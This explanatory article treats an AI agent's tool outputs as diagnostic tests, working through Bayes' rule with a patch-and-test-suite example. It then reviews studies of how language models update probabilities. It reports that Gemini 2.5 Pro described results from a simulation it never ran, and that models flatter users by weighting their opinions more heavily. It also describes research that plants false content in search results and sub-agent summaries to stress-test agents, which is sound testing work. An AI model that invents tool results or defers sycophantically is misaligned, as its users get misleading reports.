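# Treating an AI agent's tool outputs as diagnostic tests

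## Diagnostic tests and tool-using agents

A diagnostic test is a procedure whose result changes the probability that a patient has a disease. Tests are sometimes wrong, so some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative. A doctor who knows how often each error occurs, and how common the disease is among similar patients, can calculate the probability that a patient has the disease given the test result. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

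AI agents built on large language models (LLMs) are in a similar position. They search the web, run code and read reports from other programs, and any of the results can be wrong. One could treat whatever a tool sends back, its *tool return*, as a test result and ask the same two questions as for a blood test: how often does the tool err in each direction, and how probable was the claim beforehand? *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues for a version of this, in which the program that coordinates models and tools holds explicit probabilities and revises them as messages come in. Current agent software mostly works without such probabilities.

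### How a tool return reaches the model

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is any operation a developer offers to the model, such as using a search engine, querying a database or running a program.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a simple loop. The developer sends the model the user's request and a schema for each tool, which describes the tool and its inputs. The model then produces either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary code, rather than the model, carries out the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The model continues from there, perhaps with another request. The schema and the output are all it receives about a tool.

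That output is added to the model's context, the text (strictly, the tokens, or word fragments) from which the model generates its next words. It becomes more text alongside the user's question and the developer's instructions.

The standard formats for tool outputs include very little information about how far a model should trust them. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a return contains the content, an identifier that matches it to the request, and an optional error flag. The flag is for a tool that failed to run, for instance because a weather service was down, so a service that runs normally but returns the wrong temperature raises no flag. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the output is typically a string in any format the developer chooses, which the model "will interpret" as needed. In the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, a return can also carry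 notes on its intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified, but there is no field for accuracy (*Tools*, 2026). A separate set of labels describes how a tool behaves, but according to the protocol maintainers' blog (2026), client software must treat these labels as untrusted hints by default. A proposal for labels about trust and sensitivity was still a draft in March 2026.

A developer could write an error rate into a tool's description, which is free text, but the formats don't require one. The model often has other clues to a return's reliability. In the experiments in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), each search result came with a title and a web address as well as its content. An address gives some idea of who is behind a page, but it is much less informative than a measured error rate. Yang and colleagues also point out that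 errors can enter before the return reaches the agent. A search tool may write its own summary of the pages it finds, a sub-agent (a second model that does part of the work) writes a report, and a code executor runs a program that a model wrote. A return containing a mistake from any of these stages looks like a normal one. Most benchmarks of tool use, they note, rest on the assumption that returns are reliable, so a good score doesn't show how the agent handles a bad return.

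### Error rates, odds and the updating rule

Doctors have long dealt with unreliable test results, and their vocabulary applies to tool returns with small changes. The *claim* is the statement in question, such as "this patient has an infection" or "this patch is correct". The *prior* is the probability of the claim before the return, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. A *positive return* supports the claim, and a *negative return* counts against it.

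A tool's *sensitivity* is the share of true claims for which it returns a positive result, and its *specificity* is the share of false claims for which it returns a negative one. Mandell's *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*, an article for clinicians, gives a simple example of each: a test that is positive in 8 of 10 patients with the disease has a sensitivity of 0.8, and one that is negative in 9 of 10 patients without it has a specificity of 0.9.

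Sensitivity and specificity describe how likely a return is when the truth is already known. Somebody holding a return needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive returns for which the claim is true, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of negative returns for which it is false. Both depend on the tool and on how common true claims are. Mandell works through a dipstick test for urinary tract infection with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 85%. Among 1,000 women of whom 300 have an infection, the test gives 213 true positives and 105 false ones, so 67% of positive results are right. If only 5% of the women have an infection, 20% of the same test's positive results are right.

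It helps to separate what belongs to the tool from what belongs to the case, and odds do this. The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a return is how many times more probable that return is if the claim is true than if it is false:

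- for a positive return, sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- for a negative return, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the test result doesn't change the probability of the diagnosis. Mandell counts a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a diagnosis and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it.

The updating rule takes a few lines to derive. Write C for the claim and R for the return, and read P(C | R) as the probability of C given R. The probability that C and R both hold equals P(R | C) × P(C), and it also equals P(C | R) × P(R). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(R) gives Bayes' theorem:

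P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R)

The same steps work for the claim's being false:

P(not C | R) = P(R | not C) × P(not C) / P(R)

Now divide the first line by the second. P(R), which is usually the awkward quantity to find, cancels:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

In words, **posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**. The derivation does not require R to be a yes or a no, so a page of search results also has a likelihood ratio, at least in principle. The rule holds even when that ratio is very hard to measure.

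### An illustrative example: a patch and its test suite

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch, a change to a program meant to fix a bug, and the claim is "this patch is correct". The numbers here are made up. Of the patches this agent writes for bugs of this kind, 30% are correct, so the prior is 0.30. The agent's tool is a test suite, a set of small checks that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. The suite passes 90% of correct patches (sensitivity 0.90) and fails 80% of incorrect ones (specificity 0.80). A correct patch might fail because one of the tests gives inconsistent results, and an incorrect patch might pass because no test covers the part that is still broken. A pass is the positive result, and it is good news here, unlike most positive results in the medical examples.

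Out of 1,000 such patches, 300 would be correct, of which 270 would pass and 30 would fail. Of the 700 incorrect patches, 140 would pass and 560 would fail. The proportion of correct patches would therefore be 270/410, or 0.66, among those that pass and 30/590, or 0.05, among those that fail.

The odds rule gives the same answers. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 4.5 gives posterior odds of 1.93, which is a probability of 0.66. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, which lowers the probability to 0.05.

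A pass more than doubles the probability that the patch is correct, but about a third of the passing patches are still wrong. A developer who merged everything that passed would merge 140 bad patches along with 270 good ones. A failure is more informative than a pass here, because it divides the odds that the patch is correct by 8, while a pass multiplies them by 4.5.

The same agent might instead face much harder bugs and fix only 3% of them. We assume the test suite is unchanged, which is generous because hard bugs may also be harder to test for.

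| Out of 1,000 patches | Pass, prior 0.30 | Fail, prior 0.30 | Pass, prior 0.03 | Fail, prior 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 270 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Incorrect | 140 | 560 | 194 | 776 |
| Probability that the patch is correct | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

A pass still multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 4.5. But there are now many more incorrect patches than correct ones, and a fifth of the incorrect ones pass. Among patches that pass, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by seven to one, so a patch that passes its tests is probably wrong.

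How accurate a test suite needs to be depends heavily on how likely the patches were to be correct before testing, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the requirement. For a pass to raise the probability that a patch is correct to 0.95, the posterior odds have to be 19. If the prior probability is 0.30, that takes a likelihood ratio of about 44, so a suite with a sensitivity of 0.90 may pass only 2% of incorrect patches. If the prior is 0.03, it takes a ratio of over 600, and a suite with the same sensitivity may pass only about 0.15% of them.

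### How people misread test results

The usual mistake in interpreting a test result, even among people who order tests for a living, is *base-rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a tendency to underweight base-rate information when estimating probabilities. The base rate is how common the condition is in the relevant population, and in the simplest cases it is the prior. The paper gives the standard example of breast cancer screening: with a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Physicians often give the sensitivity, 80%, as the answer.

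*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, nearly all of them physicians. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, and asked how likely it was that somebody with a positive result had the disease. The median answer was 95%, which treats the specificity as if it were the predictive value. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 of the 999 without it.

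The same survey described ordinary patients and asked for the probability of disease both before and after the test, which makes it more useful than a puzzle that asks for a single number. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, where the evidence supports 3 to 9%. But respondents had also started too high, at 5% against a true figure of 0.2 to 0.3%. Morgan and colleagues divided each person's odds after the test by their odds before it to get the likelihood ratio the person had implicitly applied. For a urine culture, the median ratio was 9, which matches the evidence, but the estimates after the test were far too high because the median starting estimate was 20% for a patient whose real probability was at most 1%. For a positive exercise stress test, respondents applied a ratio of 21, where the evidence gives 2 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram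 they applied a ratio of 1, which means the typical respondent did not lower their estimate after a result that should have cut the odds at least fourfold.

Morgan and colleagues attributed most of the overestimation across all the scenarios to inflated priors. Likewise, carefully measuring the error rates of an agent's tool will not correct a guessed prior.

The survey is limited because just over half of the respondents were still in residency, and filling in a paper form is different from treating a patient. But other studies found a similar pattern. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a survey of 414 family physicians, whose median prior for breast cancer was 10% where the evidence gave 0.2%. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) found that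 only 11% of surgeons correctly weighed a low prior against a positive CT scan in a case about a wrist bone. Yet 85% of the same surgeons picked the fully Bayesian answer in at least one of the eight cases, so experts can reason this way but do so unevenly.

People solve Bayesian reasoning problems more often when the numbers are given as counts, like the 1,000 patches above, than as probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and still only 24% with counts. In their own experiment, many participants converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating. A computer program can do the calculation with one multiplication, but whether a language model, which learned largely from human writing, does better than people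 is an empirical question.

### Where the analogy holds and where it needs work

Parts of the analogy hold without adjustment. Like medical tests, tools make two kinds of error with different consequences. A false pass lets a bug into the product, while a false failure causes good work to be thrown away. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Tool calls also take time and resources, as medical tests do, because each one adds at least one round trip and puts more text into a limited context. Agents also use the same tools repeatedly, which makes an error rate meaningful. For example, someone can check a test suite's past results on thousands of patches.

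A dipstick changes color, but a search engine returns paragraphs, and someone has to decide which ones count as positive. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, because many tests give a number and clinicians choose a cutoff. Mandell explains that moving the cutoff to catch more disease also produces more false alarms. A rule for reading text as "supports the claim" or "counts against it" works like a cutoff, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are only defined once the rule is fixed. The rule can also have more than two categories. Mandell describes grouping white blood cell counts into several levels, each with its own likelihood ratio, and one could do the same for a patch that fails 1 test out of 200 and a patch that fails 150. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that a model of how probable each message is, given the truth, can be wrong when the messages are this complicated.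 They recommend checking the model against outcomes and updating more cautiously than the formula would allow.

Claims are a harder problem, I̶ think

Most diagnoses come with a *reference standard*, the best available way of finding out the truth. For a urinary infection, it is a laboratory culture. For "this patch is correct", it might be a maintainer's review or a larger set of hidden tests, and the two will sometimes disagree. In a code-writing example from Papamarkou and colleagues, the unknown is whether the code passes all its tests. The test run therefore settles the question, and only the messages before it, such as a warning from a program that scans the code for flaws, count as evidence. In the patch example, the test run is itself evidence, because a patch can pass the tests and still be incorrect. Either definition is coherent, but error rates measured under one don't apply under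 the other. A tool's output has no sensitivity or specificity for a looser claim, such as "this is the best explanation of the outage", until someone rewrites the claim as a statement that could turn out true or false.

Tools also change over time. Model Context Protocol allows a server's set of tools to change, and even a tool that keeps its name may have a new search index or model behind it, so an error rate measured in March may not hold in June. The agent also affects the result, because it words the search query and often writes the program that the code executor runs. The same tool can therefore be reliable for one agent and unreliable for another. Papamarkou and colleagues warn that repeated calls can yield correlated evidence. If the suite has no test for the broken part of a patch, the patch will pass on the second run as it did on the first, so multiplying the odds by 4.5 again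 would be a mistake.

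## How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

The results of studies comparing language models with Bayes' rule look contradictory. Some models updated too little on new evidence, others updated too much, and a few matched the exact answer to three decimal places. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different abilities.

To follow Bayes' rule, a model first needs to be coherent, meaning that the probabilities it states are consistent with one another. A model that puts the chance that a patch is correct at 0.6 and the chance that it is incorrect at 0.5 is incoherent before it sees any evidence, because the two should add up to 1. The model also needs to calculate correctly, such as getting from the prior of 0.30 and the test suite's error rates to a posterior of 0.66. Finally, it needs to estimate likelihoods itself, because tool outputs seldom come with error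 rates, and a bad estimate gives a bad posterior even when the arithmetic is right.

### Betting tests of coherence

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested coherence with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. They treated a stated probability as a fair price, so a 50% probability meant paying 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happened. In separate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. Anyone who bought both tickets at those prices would pay $1.05 and collect $1, whoever won.

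The test used 30 scenarios about politics, markets and technology, ten for each of three rules. An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1. Rewording a question must not change the answer. And an event can't be more probable than a broader event that contains it. Gemini broke this last rule when it gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. The other two models were Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B from Alibaba. (The "31B" means 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.)

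When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and 1 in 30 for Gemma.

The test counted even a gap of one percentage point as a failure. The models' answers also had some randomness, which may explain part of the incoherence. Whatever the cause, an agent that asks a model for the prior in one call and the posterior in another may get inconsistent numbers. Within one conversation, the earlier answers are in the context, so the model can make later ones consistent with them.

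Passing the test is a low bar, though. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would pass all 30 scenarios.

### Calculating a posterior from supplied numbers

To test how well a language model calculates, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, an invented science in which the model must identify a protein. Each world has eight kinds of protein, eight attributes and six possible experiments, all with made-up names so that knowledge from training doesn't help. The prompt contains everything needed to apply Bayes' rule: the prior probability of each protein, how each attribute varies within each kind, and how an experiment's result depends on the attributes. After each result, the model states a probability for every protein. A program then picks the experiment that looks most informative given those probabilities.

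In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the likelihood comes from the formula for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The problem works like the breast cancer puzzle, except that there are eight hypotheses and the formula replaces the test's sensitivity.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Write p(h) for the correct posterior of hypothesis h and q(h) for the model's answer. Then, adding up over all the hypotheses,

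KL = Σ p(h) × ln [p(h) / q(h)]

The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. In the patch example, the correct posterior after a pass is 0.66. A model that answers 0.50 scores 0.05, one that answers 0.90 scores 0.21, and one that answers 0.99 scores 0.93. The last score is so much higher because an answer of 0.99 gives an incorrect patch a probability of only 0.01, when the correct probability is 0.34. Filbry and colleagues chose this version of the measure to penalize models that discard a hypothesis too early. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, since multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero.

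Filbry and colleagues ran the simple version on Qwen 2.5 32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models first had to answer without written reasoning, and all five drifted far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. Their updating errors contributed to this gap both directly and by leading to less useful experiments.

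In one example of this error, four proteins had equal priors, and a single measurement ruled out two of them almost completely. The correct posteriors for the other two were 0.967 and 0.033, but Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. The model favored the right protein, but its answer implied that the measurement was only 1.8 times as probable under that protein as under the other. The correct ratio was about 29.

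The same model gave 0.967 and 0.033 with reasoning switched on, which let it write out its working before answering. Across the simple worlds, the three newer models with a reasoning mode came close to zero divergence regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips or cases where the model reached its output limit before finishing. However, the models often reached the right answer and then used thousands of tokens rechecking it.

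The hard version has no formula for the answer. Attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways, and each experiment mixes several of them and adds noise. The practical method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random proteins of each kind and averages how well they predict the result. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning alone, the model set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as the method to use. In a worked case, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct posterior was 26%, and 10% to the most probable protein, whose correct posterior was 36%. When instructed not to simulate, the model stopped inventing results, but its rough approximations gave 0% to two proteins that should have had 16% and 26%.

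With a Python tool, the model wrote and ran a correct simulation, and every probability in that case came within two percentage points of the reference. Across all runs, it performed as well as the Bayesian program. This is good evidence that a model can do difficult updating with code, though it comes from one model. Not every model invented a simulation when it lacked the tool. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and went straight to approximating.

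ProteinWorld is much harder than the patch example, so a model that can solve it should easily solve the patch example if someone gives it the prior and the error rates and lets it work through the calculation.

### Updating on the model's own likelihoods

Filbry and colleagues' other task was a game of 20 Questions with 40 target animals. They couldn't specify the probability of every answer to every question for every animal, so they took the likelihoods from the model itself. They asked it how probable a "yes" would be to each question if the animal were, say, a sea otter, and multiplied the answers together. Separately, they asked it how well a sea otter fitted the whole list of questions and answers. A consistent model would produce the same distribution over animals both ways, even if its beliefs about the animals were wrong.

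Without reasoning, none of the models stayed consistent for long, and the weaker ones ended up assigning almost no probability to the right animal. Reasoning helped all three models that had it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. That is a weaker result than the same model's in ProteinWorld, possibly because the two sets of answers came from separate prompts, which is also where most of the incoherence in the betting tests appeared.

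Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measuring the probabilities that models gave to continuations of a text rather than asking the models questions. They used models trained only to predict text, from GPT-2 to a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. For example, they measured the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is". They also measured the probability of a remark about liking "social observers" after each author's name, and the ratio of these two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio. They then added that remark to the text and measured how far the odds between the two authors moved.

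The expected and observed shifts were correlated in every model, and more strongly in larger ones. Among the tabulated models, the correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen. Correlation doesn't show whether the shifts were large enough, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. The models moved too little. On a logarithmic scale, the observed shift was between 30% and 48% of the expected one. At 48%, a test suite's likelihood ratio of 4.5 would have the effect of a ratio of about 2.1, and a pass would raise the probability of a correct patch from 0.30 to 0.47 instead of 0.66. Even the largest models moved the odds in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

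Imran and colleagues were not certain why the models under-updated. They suspect it has to do with their evidence phrases, which were much less probable as text than the authors' names. Errors in the measured likelihoods would also make the shift look smaller than it was. The result is therefore less reliable as a measure of how far each model falls short of Bayes' rule than as evidence that larger models follow it more closely.

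*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and predicted the next flip after each one. The coin landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. If every bias is equally probable beforehand, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so 75 heads in 100 flips gives 76/102, or about 0.75. Samanta and colleagues compared the Bayesian estimate with the probability the model gave to the word "heads" as its answer.

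The models' probabilities mostly moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went toward 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues interpret the larger models' behavior as over-updating, but it could also reflect how the question was asked. If a coin lands heads three times in four and someone asks for a prediction, the best answer is "heads" every time. A model that puts nearly all its probability on that word may be answering well without being overconfident about the coin. Asking the models for the chance of heads would have distinguished between the two explanations.

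The same benchmark includes a movie recommendation task, in which the model must infer a viewer's type and then predict that viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models were better at inferring the type but did not reliably predict ratings better. So a model can draw the right conclusion from evidence and still fail to use it in the next step.

### How much weight the prior keeps

A model that ends up with too high a probability may have ignored the prior or exaggerated the evidence. Economists separate these errors with a formula known as Grether's α-β model, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, adopt for language models. In terms of odds, it is

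posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case in which both exponents are 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, a β below 1 means too small a response to the evidence, and a β above 1 means too large a response. For the patch that passes its tests, they give:

| Weights | Posterior, prior 0.30 | Posterior, prior 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.66 | 0.12 |
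| α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| α = 0, β = 1 (prior ignored) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| α = 1, β = 2 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Neglecting the prior causes a modest error when the prior is 0.30 and a large one when it is 0.03. A single answer isn't enough to identify which error an agent is making. An agent that answers 0.75 in the first column might have an α of 0.5, or it might have an α of 1 and a β of about 1.3. Distinguishing these requires varying the prior and the evidence separately.

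The game of 20 Questions and the published worked cases from ProteinWorld all start from equal priors, so a model could neglect base rates completely and still get them right. This is because two equally probable hypotheses have prior odds of 1 in the formula, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used a task with an uneven prior. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, were told which of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated the chance again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses of each sex perform surgery. Both models' second estimates came close to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from their other estimates.

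This is weaker evidence of base-rate use than it seems, because in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the surgeon must be the doctor whatever the prior. The order of the questions also had a large effect. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100% when it estimated the likelihoods first, but the median posterior was 95% when it estimated them last. Stating the likelihoods first seems to have made the posteriors consistent with them.

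*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that evidence in the context can completely override a model's prior. Their system generates scientific hypotheses and looks for results that change the probability a model assigns to them. It measures that probability by asking the model many times whether a hypothesis is true and counting the answers. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. After the researchers showed it 25 statements in favor and 25 against, the probability fell to 0.51. Explicitly updating the prior on the same evidence gave 0.74.

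The 0.74 comes from pooling the model's answers before and after the evidence with equal weight, which puts it about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51. This calculation uses no likelihood ratio, so 0.74 shouldn't be treated as the right answer against which 0.51 is an error. If the 50 statements balanced, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability should have stayed at 0.96. If 25 contrary findings would be very surprising for a true hypothesis, the probability should have fallen, perhaps a long way. The test doesn't specify which case applies, but GPT-4o's answer after the evidence showed no visible effect of a strong prior. The wording may have contributed, since the system's standard prompt asks for a judgment "based on the available evidence from prior experiments". The test also covered only one hypothesis and one model, which OpenAI released in 2024.

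Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to choose experiments, such as which ingredients to combine in a chemical reaction, and returned real results from published datasets. The models had reasoning switched on for the tests of belief. They might become entrenched, holding on to what they knew about chemistry whatever the data showed, or they might over-react to a few noisy results.

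The correct posterior is unknown in such a task, so Akke and colleagues relied on the fact that a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. In the patch example, the suite passes 41% of patches, which gives a posterior of 0.66, and fails 59%, which gives 0.05. The expected posterior is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 = 0.30, the same as the prior. An agent gives new data too much weight if its high probabilities tend to fall when data arrive and its low ones tend to rise. It is entrenched if its high probabilities tend to rise further and its low ones tend to fall further. A companion test checks whether the probabilities move more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

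Every model over-reacted on every dataset in both tests. Beliefs shifted most with the first batch of data, roughly three times as much as in later rounds. The over-reaction also occurred when the prompt replaced the chemical names with unrelated words such as car models and trees, so a failure to recall chemistry can't be the only cause.

The main weakness is that another language model estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, and nobody asked the models themselves for probabilities. Noise in such estimates looks like over-reaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance will tend to be lower the next time. Akke and colleagues corrected for this, and they got the same result when they instead inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. In the earlier work they review that found entrenchment, models reasoned repeatedly about forecasts or academic papers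 without receiving new data. An agent that calls tools is closer to the biochemical setting, since it receives new data at every step.

### A user's opinion as evidence

Agents also receive opinions. If a user writes "I think this patch is fine", a Bayesian should become more confident in the patch to the extent that the user is more likely to write this about a correct patch than about a faulty one. It is hard to tell such a reasonable update from flattery, or *sycophancy*.

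*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy by attributing the same opinion to different people. Models predicted how a conversation would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether it was acceptable in a given country. Each model estimated a posterior with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of a named third party, and then with the same opinion from the user. The measure of sycophancy is the change in the posterior when the opinion comes from the user instead of the third party.

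The user's opinion moved every model further than a third party's did, but the size of the difference varied widely. Changing the source from a third party to the user multiplied the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 1.08 for GPT-4o mini. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, it multiplied them by about 3.2, although the third party's opinion had hardly moved that model. Samanta and colleagues found a related bias in how models judged social conflicts. The models favored the user more when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same facts.

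A threefold change in the odds is hard to defend when the prompt gives no sign that the user is better informed. Some extra weight could still be rational, because users often know more about their own situation than a named stranger does.

Atwell and colleagues also asked the models for their priors and likelihoods, then calculated the implied posterior. A user's opinion increased the error in models' answers that were already too high and reduced it in answers that were too low. But the calculated posterior leaves out the opinion, as if it carried no information, so the comparison can't show whether a model gave the opinion the right weight.

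Their results also depended heavily on how the prompt asked for a probability, even though the evidence was the same. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's stated posteriors differed from the implied ones by about 0.20 (root mean square error) when the prompt asked for a percentage, and by 0.42 when it asked how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the error rose from 0.27 to 0.50.

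### Judging how strong the evidence is

Few of these studies test whether a model's likelihoods are accurate. A model can be perfectly consistent with its own estimates even when they are wrong, for example if it estimates that no nurse ever takes part in surgery.

Cheng and colleagues come closest. They divided criminal trials from the archives of London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of testimony and gave these to several models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, in three rounds. The models were given no numbers and had to judge how strongly each piece pointed to guilt. To get a reference answer, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the strength of every piece, checked its ratings against those of human volunteers, and multiplied the likelihoods in cases where the pieces were roughly independent.

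The larger models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with this reference, and the smaller models' correlated less. Stronger evidence changed the models' probabilities more, and the order of the testimony made only a limited difference. These results suggest some ability to weigh evidence in ordinary language. But the reference is itself a model's judgment that people found reasonable, and nobody knows how often a given kind of testimony accompanied guilt in the 1700s.

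### Why the results differ

| Test | Models | Written reasoning | Source of the probabilities | Source of the likelihoods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinWorld, simple (Filbry and colleagues) | Five, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 | No | Stated by the model | Prompt | Large errors |
| ProteinWorld, simple (Filbry and colleagues) | Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 | Yes | Stated by the model | Prompt | Nearly exact |
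| Favorite authors (Imran and colleagues) | GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5 | No | Probabilities of words | Model | Moved too little |
| Coin flips (Samanta and colleagues) | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | No | Probability of the answer "heads" | Implied by the task | Small models moved too little, large ones too far |
| Balanced statements (Agarwal and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No | Repeated true-or-false answers | None specified | Prior disappeared |
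| Biochemical experiments (Akke and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 and four others | Yes | Inferred from reasoning and choices | Model | Moved too far |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of reasoning, because Filbry and colleagues tested the same models on the same task with and without it. Most of the poor results in the table come from models that had to answer immediately. That is a severe restriction for a calculation with several steps, which most people couldn't do immediately either.

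The age of the model matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of reasoning, because the models in the coin and author tests are old and none of them wrote out any working. Gemma 4 is much newer, but without reasoning it still got ProteinWorld wrong. A newer model may therefore still update incorrectly if the developer has turned reasoning off to save time or money.

Some of the remaining differences between results come from how researchers obtained the probabilities. The probability a model assigns to a word, the percentage it states and a count of its true-or-false answers are different quantities. The results from BASIL show that even changing how the same model is asked can double the measured error. A claim that models "under-update" or "over-update" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

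The models in the biochemical study were recent and did reason, yet they still over-reacted. The most important difference from ProteinWorld is probably that they weren't told how noisy the data were. ProteinWorld's prompt gives the exact likelihood of every result, so the model only has to calculate, whereas in the biochemical task the model had to judge for itself how much a handful of measurements meant. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of possibilities and how beliefs were measured. Running the same task with and without the likelihoods in the prompt would test this.

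A coding agent usually has to guess the likelihood ratio, because it receives only a message such as "200 tests passed." The biochemical results suggest that it may then treat the pass as stronger evidence than it is. If its prompt includes the prior of 0.30 and the suite's error rates, and the model can reason or run code, it will probably calculate the posterior of 0.66 correctly.

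## How agents respond when a tool returns something wrong

Researchers can test how much an agent trusts its tools by planting errors in the tools' outputs and checking whether the agent repeats them in its final answer. Agents often do. But an agent that trusts a reliable tool will sometimes repeat the tool's mistakes, just as a doctor who follows a good test will treat some healthy patients. Whether the agent trusts the tool too much depends on how often the tool is right and on what the agent knew without it.

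### Planted errors in search results, summaries and code output

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools and changed only the part of each return that mattered for the answer.

The models answered 418 factual questions using web search. They wrote their own queries, but another model rewrote the real search results to contain a wrong answer before returning them. A plausible error was a value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. An unrelated error was the answer to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. An invented error was a made-up name, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

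Yang and colleagues had models summarize papers and novels using five sentences on each from a sub-agent. They either replaced one main claim in those sentences with a false one or added a false claim and kept the rest.

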